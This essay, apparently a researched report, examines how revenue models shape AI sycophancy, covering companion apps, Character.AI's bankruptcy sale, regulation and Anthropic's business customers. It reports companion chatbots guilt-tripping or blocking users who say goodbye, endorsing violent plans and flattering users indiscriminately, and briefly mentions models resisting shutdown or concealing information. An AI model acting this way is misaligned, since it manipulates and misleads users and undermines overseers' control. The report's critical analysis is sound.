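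Attachment doesn't make everyone pay, though. At $9.99 a month, the price of Character.AI's older subscription, $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 people, or 2% of monthly users. If all subscribers had the $4.99 plan, the share would be about 5%, so at least 95% of users apparently paid nothing.

### When a friend disagrees

Suppose the sister has talked to a Replika every evening for a year about her mother's care, and it has always taken her side. Then one evening it says that her brother has a point about his mortgage. Because she regards it as a friend, this may feel like disloyalty rather than the unwelcome advice it would be from a search engine or a work assistant.

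No experiment seems to have directly tested whether users take a companion's disagreement as rejection. It is plausible, because in 2023 Replika users took a change in the app's rules as rejection by someone they loved. *Alignment Is Not Enough* also describes people who felt that their Replika had needs and emotions they had to look after. Someone who believes that is likely to take disagreement as a sign of how the companion feels about them. OpenAI faced a milder form of the same problem when it tried to retire GPT-4o.

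Users' attachment to a companion can protect a company that lets the companion disagree with them. Someone who has used the app for a year would lose that shared history by leaving, so they may forgive an awkward conversation more readily than a new user would. People also tolerate criticism from friends that they would not accept from strangers.

The two effects apply at different times. A companion that has challenged its user since the first week can keep doing so without changing character, but if it has agreed for a year, making it challenge the user risks another backlash like that of February 2023. Companies that start with an agreeable companion may therefore find it expensive to make it more candid later, even if they would have lost few customers by making it candid from the start.

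### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

The best evidence on how companion apps retain users comes from how the apps respond when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply.

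Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. PolyBuzz did so in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The pressure came after only four exchanges in a new conversation, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

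PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads at the time, while Replika and Character.AI did not. The three apps with ads used pressure in 43% of cases, compared with 29% for the other two. This is weak evidence that advertising caused the difference, because the apps also differ in their characters and audiences. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it carried ads and had earlier selected its chatbot's replies to lengthen conversations.

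De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

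| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 70 |

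Every kind of pressure kept people talking longer. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more messages, comes from hinting that the companion had something else to say. Those participants stayed for an average of 98 seconds instead of 16, a small increase in absolute terms.

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics drew short, irritated replies, and people who felt angrier sent more messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept answering out of politeness, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

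As the ratings in the last column show, needy and controlling replies made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others. Hinting that the companion had one more thing to say was the most effective way to keep people talking, and it did not raise their intention to quit. A company that compared only these results would choose the hint. However, the people who gave the ratings had read a single exchange with an imaginary app, and they might have felt differently after many evenings of the same hint.

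These findings don't measure moral agreement. When a companion begs the sister not to leave the chat, it opposes what she has just said she wants. The same app could also tell her every night that she is right about her brother, then make her feel guilty for going to bed. The study can't show how much of the apps' retention comes from taking the user's side.

### Do companions approve of what users do?

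Most direct evidence on that question comes from extreme cases. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Prosecutors read out his messages to a Replika companion, which said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin and called his purpose very wise. In a lawsuit, two Texas families allege that a Character.AI chatbot suggested to a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Fortune, 2025).

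These cases show that companions have endorsed, or allegedly endorsed, terrible plans, but they are little evidence of how often a companion tells people they are right in an ordinary quarrel. The tests that gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both sides of a conflict did not include companion apps, and nobody appears to have run the same test on Replika or Character.AI.

Such a test would also be harder to interpret. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, and a character described as a ruthless crime boss may approve of revenge because that is its role. A researcher would have to separate approval that is part of the story from approval that users apply to their own lives. Replika would be easier to test, since it presents itself as the user's friend in real life.

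Some customers dislike constant agreement. Someone who had bought Replika four years earlier complained in an Apple App Store review that updates had made the companion worse: "She agrees to all I say." One review can't show what most subscribers want, but it suggests that a companion that never disagrees may stop feeling like a person. A company that sells a relationship has a commercial reason to avoid that. Companion companies could reasonably argue that a good friend sometimes says no, but neither Replika nor Character.AI seems to advertise this.

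### Lonely users and adults' choices

The strongest argument for companion apps is that they help some people feel less alone. Contrary Research quotes six studies from 2024, which found that AI companions eased loneliness about as well as talking to another person and better than watching YouTube videos. In one data set, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, was also an author of this research.

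The benefit came largely from feeling heard, so a companion could probably provide much of it without always taking the user's side. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the relief may also fade or have social downsides over longer periods.

Defenders also point to adults' freedom to choose. In 2025 Character.AI asked to appeal a ruling in a Florida lawsuit, arguing that its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from AI (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). When the company decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, Kathleen Farley of the trade group Chamber of Progress compared the restriction to age ratings for films and video games (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Her comparison suggests that companies should keep children out and let adults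 decide for themselves.

Replika's subscribers could fairly say that in 2023 the company took away something they had knowingly paid for. An adult may prefer a companion that always takes their side, much as some people prefer novels with happy endings. User choice is a weaker defense of tactics that work against a decision the user has already made. Most of the study participants who stayed after a companion replied manipulatively to their goodbye were still trying to leave.

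### Rules aimed at the business

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Replika's owner was not on the list. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, which bears directly on their incentive to agree with users. It used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

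California's SB 243, the best-known state law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which adds to a company's expected losses. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on disclosure and suicide risk.

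An earlier draft of SB 243 addressed the business model more directly by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision. The enacted law allows a company to sell subscriptions to adults by having its companion tell them every day that they are right.

A second California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion that could foreseeably put validating their beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or their safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. Such a rule would be hard to enforce in moral disputes, where the facts often can't settle whether the companion should have agreed.

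Lawsuits have probably affected Character.AI more than any of these rules. In early 2026, it settled several cases over teenagers' self-harm and suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General has also sued, alleging that its characters entice children in a way that puts engagement above their wellbeing. Adams partly blamed legal costs for the bankruptcy. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's filings indicate the business was unsustainable even without those costs. The bankruptcy is therefore not clear evidence that lawsuits can make it unprofitable to foster attachment.

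On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, at a little over $32 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The bid comes to about $2.70 for each of the 12 million monthly users, compared with $100 in the invented example. The price suggests that two hours a day of someone's attention is worth little to a buyer unless that person also pays, although a loss-making company will always look cheap in a bankruptcy sale.

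The sale includes adults' chat histories, so that those users can continue with the same characters, but excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. Forty-two state attorneys general had moved in November to block the sale over the privacy of children's conversations, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

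## Claude and the sale of AI to businesses

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who want work done, often programming, whereas Character.AI's users wanted companionship. Anthropic's revenue model should encourage a developer to build an assistant that contradicts people, if any model does.

### Why Anthropic refused ads

In February 2026, as OpenAI prepared to show its first ads, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits. One with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell, so users might doubt even its honest recommendations.

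Anthropic also objected to ads that appear beside a conversation without influencing the answers. It argued that such ads still reward a company for how long people spend with an assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. It added that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

The point about return visits is stronger than the point about time. Many of ChatGPT's advertisers pay by the click and so pay nothing extra for idle time, but only people who visit can see an ad. Subscriptions also depend on return visits, because people who stop using Claude will eventually cancel. More than nine months before ChatGPT had ads, OpenAI chose HH based partly on return visits. Anthropic therefore overstated its case when it wrote that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", because there is also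 an incentive to give whatever answer keeps a subscriber paying. This matters for questions like the siblings', since Anthropic found that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal.

Anthropic called the promise a choice with tradeoffs and said it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to "revisit this approach". It wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings when users ask. The post doesn't mention a commission, but if Anthropic charged one, as Meta plans to with Muse, it would earn more if the sister booked her weekend away than if she decided against it.

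Selling shares to the public could add pressure to find new income. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion. The new shareholders couldn't easily force the company to sell ads, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect most of the directors. A decision to start selling ads would more likely come from Anthropic's own managers.

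Anthropic publicized its decision with Super Bowl commercials that showed assistants inserting advertisements into personal advice. Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest and said OpenAI knew its users would reject ads inserted that way, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*. He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI felt it had to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

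The remark about price is only partly fair. *Sam Altman got exceptionally testy over Claude Super Bowl ads* notes that Claude also has a free version and that its paid plans, at $17, $100 and $200, cost about as much as ChatGPT's. However, Claude has no equivalent to ChatGPT's $8 plan, which carries ads.

Altman's argument about scale is better. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Because Anthropic has relatively few free users, it can more easily cover their cost with revenue from businesses. This arrangement resembles the surcharge on businesses that Zoë Hitzig suggested as an alternative to ads in ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it could support a billion people.

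### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by use provided 79% of it and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that draws on the company's securities filing.

This split doesn't separate businesses from consumers, because the subscriptions include business plans and some individuals pay for extra use on top of their plans. Consumers probably provide less than 21% of revenue, but this can't be confirmed from the figures. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) and Morningstar had estimated the business share at about 80%, which is close to the filing's 79% but measures something different.

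Anthropic has more financial reason to please a large customer than a small one. Over the twelve months to September, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Large customers spent an average of roughly $2.2 million each and small ones roughly $230. Losing one average large customer would therefore cost Anthropic as much as losing about 9,500 small ones. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

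*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that many of these customers pay by use and make no multiyear commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than the $17 billion it had earned in the previous three months. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work to whichever does it better. Customers can show dissatisfaction by sending Anthropic less work, without waiting for a renewal date.

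So far, Anthropic's business customers have mostly sent more work. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. PitchBook had estimated 140% to 170%. Anthropic's growth thus depends heavily on persuading existing customers to give Claude more work, which they are unlikely to do if they have to redo what it produces.

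According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, the filing also lists among Anthropic's main risks that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Sacra's summary gives resisting shutdown and concealing information as examples, and mentions liabilities that could exceed the company's insurance. These failures are far more dramatic than telling a sister that her brother is selfish, and an investor worried about them could reasonably ignore whether the models agree with users' moral judgments.

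### What changes when a business pays

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company proposes a way of storing claims that will lose records on busy days. An agreeable assistant praises the design, which pleases the programmer, and builds it. Weeks later, the employer pays $15,000 for three engineers to spend a week repairing the damage. If the employer compares assistants by how often their work needs repair, it will prefer one that objects to such designs.

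Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so a five-token compliment costs a business a hundredth of a cent. The business loses money mainly through what it does after the assistant agrees.

Charging by use complicates this, because Anthropic also earns money from Claude's mistakes. If Claude uses five million output tokens to build the flawed system and another five million to rebuild it, the insurer pays $200 instead of $100. Anthropic is worse off only if the insurer notices and goes elsewhere.

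Buyers seem to be watching their costs. Axios cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported that AI had saved them less than 10%. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new model made each task 40% cheaper for customers than Opus 5 had. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. It would have less reason to give up that revenue if its customers could not switch to a competitor.

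Revenue may respond to a model's quality within months. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. One commentator linked the slowdown to a period when Claude was weaker relative to its competitors and users disliked several new versions, but he also mentioned concerns about data retention and a possible summer dip (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

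A business may also pay for the assistant that both sides of a quarrel consult. For example, two colleagues might blame each other for a missed deadline and each ask the company's assistant who was at fault. If it tells both that they are right, each may become more stubborn, and their employer pays for the time they spend arguing as well as for the two conversations. When the siblings consult an assistant separately, no single customer bears the combined cost. An employer that read both conversations would have a clear reason to object to the assistant siding with each user. But few employers are likely to read them, and staff would have good reason to resent it if they did.

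Employees' preferences still affect Anthropic's income. In the hypothetical business contract described earlier, keeping an individual employee as a user was worth nothing, because employees were assumed not to decide on renewal. But Claude's self-service Enterprise plan charges $20 a month for each employee and bills their use separately. According to the filing, spending averages under $75 a month for each person who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding. If employees find Claude unpleasant and use it less, Anthropic earns less even if their employer keeps the plan.

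### "You're absolutely right!"

Some of Claude's paying users have complained that it agrees too much. In 2025 a user of Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs tests, filed a bug report titled *Claude says “You're absolutely right!” about everything*. According to the report, Claude Code gave this answer even when the user had written only "Yes please", which can't be right or wrong. The phrase appeared in a significant share of replies. The summary attributes the habit to training on the judgements of human raters, who tend to prefer agreeable answers.

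Programmers who use OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, have the same worry. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) suggests giving Codex standing instructions to consider at least one alternative before carrying out the user's plan, to list failed tests as well as passed ones, and never to write "Great idea".

The same guide describes an experiment called Silicon Mirror, which combined instructions against sycophancy with a second step that critiqued the model's drafts. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 9.6% to 1.4% across 437 scenarios designed to provoke them. A customer who wants less agreement can therefore get it without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

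These complaints are good evidence that some paying customers dislike flattery. Many programmers choose and pay for their own tools, so the complaints don't depend on the buyer and the user being different people. Programmers differ from other users because their work gets tested. A faulty program will crash even if the assistant praised it, so praise only delays the bad news. The sister has no such test of her argument with her brother. A programmer who is irritated by flattery at work could still welcome it after a family row.

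The complaints were also about the phrase "You're absolutely right!" Anthropic could train Claude never to write it and still have a model that builds whatever flawed design it is given. Banning "Great idea" has the same weakness, although asking for alternatives and failed tests does more to address the problem.

Customers' irritation with Claude's flattery did not visibly hurt sales. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Customers apparently put up with the flattery because the code was useful. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that participants cared much more about having a better model than a less sycophantic one.

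### When the buyer prefers agreement

Many deployers use a model to serve their own customers and may want it to be agreeable. A shop might tell its assistant to reassure people about expensive purchases. A companion app can also be a deployer, with its own incentives.

Suppose the sister talks for an evening to a companion that runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The app resends the conversation so far with each new message, so the evening might use 300,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens. At list prices of $2 and $10 per million, the app would owe Anthropic 66 cents, before any discount for repeated text. Anthropic would earn more the longer she stayed, much as if it ran the companion itself. Thirty such evenings would cost the app about $20, more than many companion apps charge per month. A cheaper model would probably suit the app better, which limits Anthropic's exposure to this business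 but doesn't protect the sister.

A deployer's interests can also conflict with the user's. Suppose the sister asks the assistant in her employer's benefits portal whether it would be selfish to take a month's unpaid leave to care for her mother. Her employer would rather have her at work, so an assistant that served the employer's interest might stress how much her colleagues depend on her. That advice would be less sycophantic but no more honest.

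Developers have only partial control over what their customers do with a model. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which put another company between Anthropic and many of its customers. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Some outside experts think much of this came from companies copying Claude's abilities to train their own models, so the figure is weak evidence about companion apps. It does show that Anthropic's rules for deployers are not always enforced.

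Most buyers test a model only on the work they want it to do. An insurer might give three models 500 programming tasks and choose the one that completes the most. A law firm might check whether each model finds the risky clause in a contract. Neither has a reason to test what the model tells siblings who disagree about their mother's care. A developer can win both customers with a model that is strict about code and contracts but tells each sibling they are right. Training a model to report failed tests might also make it more candid about family quarrels, but the developer would have to measure that separately.

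Anthropic's subscriptions also give it a direct interest in pleasing individuals. Individuals' fees are a small part of its revenue because it depends on businesses, but they are still substantial. Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in nine months. If individuals paid only a third of that, their fees would come to about $3 billion a year, as much as ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue after Cyber Monday.

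### Do business-funded developers ship less agreeable models?

If business revenue discourages agreement, Claude should agree with people less than assistants from companies that depend more on consumers or advertisers. The closest published test is Klem and Peters' study of quarrels told from both sides. In the consumer apps, Claude cleared both people of blame somewhat less often than ChatGPT but nearly twice as often as Gemini, whose owner, Google, makes most of its money from ads. With 1,000 conflicts, chance could shift each model's rate by about three percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between Claude and Gemini.

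Claude's advantage over ChatGPT disappeared when the researchers used the API, as many businesses do. In the same API tests, DeepSeek, which competes for developers by offering cheaper models, absolved both sides in most conflicts. Selling to developers evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's model will judge conflicts consistently.

One result weakly supports the prediction. Claude's rate was 16 points higher in the consumer app than through the API, and ChatGPT's was 25 points higher. OpenAI depends more on consumers, so it may have had a stronger reason to make its app agreeable. But the cause of these differences is unknown, and DeepSeek's rate was lower in its app.

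Other tests rank the companies differently. In Jain and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 became more lenient when given information about the user, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, however, Claude 4.6 Opus held steady and GPT-4o Mini did not. These differences may reflect the models' age and size more than who paid for them. In the comparison of 54 models described earlier, all eight companies' models leaned towards the user's view.

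The companies' own measurements can't settle the matter either, because the companies used different conversations and graders. OpenAI's system card reported a much lower sycophancy score for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. Anthropic's automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice, and in 38% of those about spirituality. Each company can compare its own models over time, but a buyer can't use these figures to choose between companies.

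Anthropic's study suggests that an average can hide large differences between topics. A buyer who saw only the 9% average would not expect the rate for spirituality to be four times as high. As with moral questions, users seldom find out that an answer to a spiritual question was wrong. Even so, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time will probably miss many cases where a model agrees with each user on a moral question. The sister's conversation contains only her account, and supporting her may be reasonable based on that account.

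Even if Claude had clearly been the least agreeable, that would have been weak support for the prediction. With four companies, the one most dependent on businesses would have a one-in-four chance of coming out least agreeable by luck alone. The companies also mix their sources of revenue, and their AI models change quickly. Klem and Peters tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May, and by the autumn Anthropic was selling Sonnet 5.5.

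Similar training methods could make models similarly sycophantic whatever their developers sell. In the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, most of the sycophancy was present before any training on people's preferences. When developers do train on preferences, who rates the answers may matter more than who buys the product. The paid workers who rated answers for Anthropic rewarded validation of bad moral claims much less than visitors to Chatbot Arena did, and a company funded by consumers could hire such workers too.

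Companies also differ in how much they care about sycophancy for reasons other than money. Anthropic had built a test for it by 2022, before it had business customers. Its first year of commercial sales was 2023, when it earned $41 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If a future version of Claude agrees with people less than its competitors do, the cause could be its paying customers or the concerns Anthropic's founders had before they had any customers.
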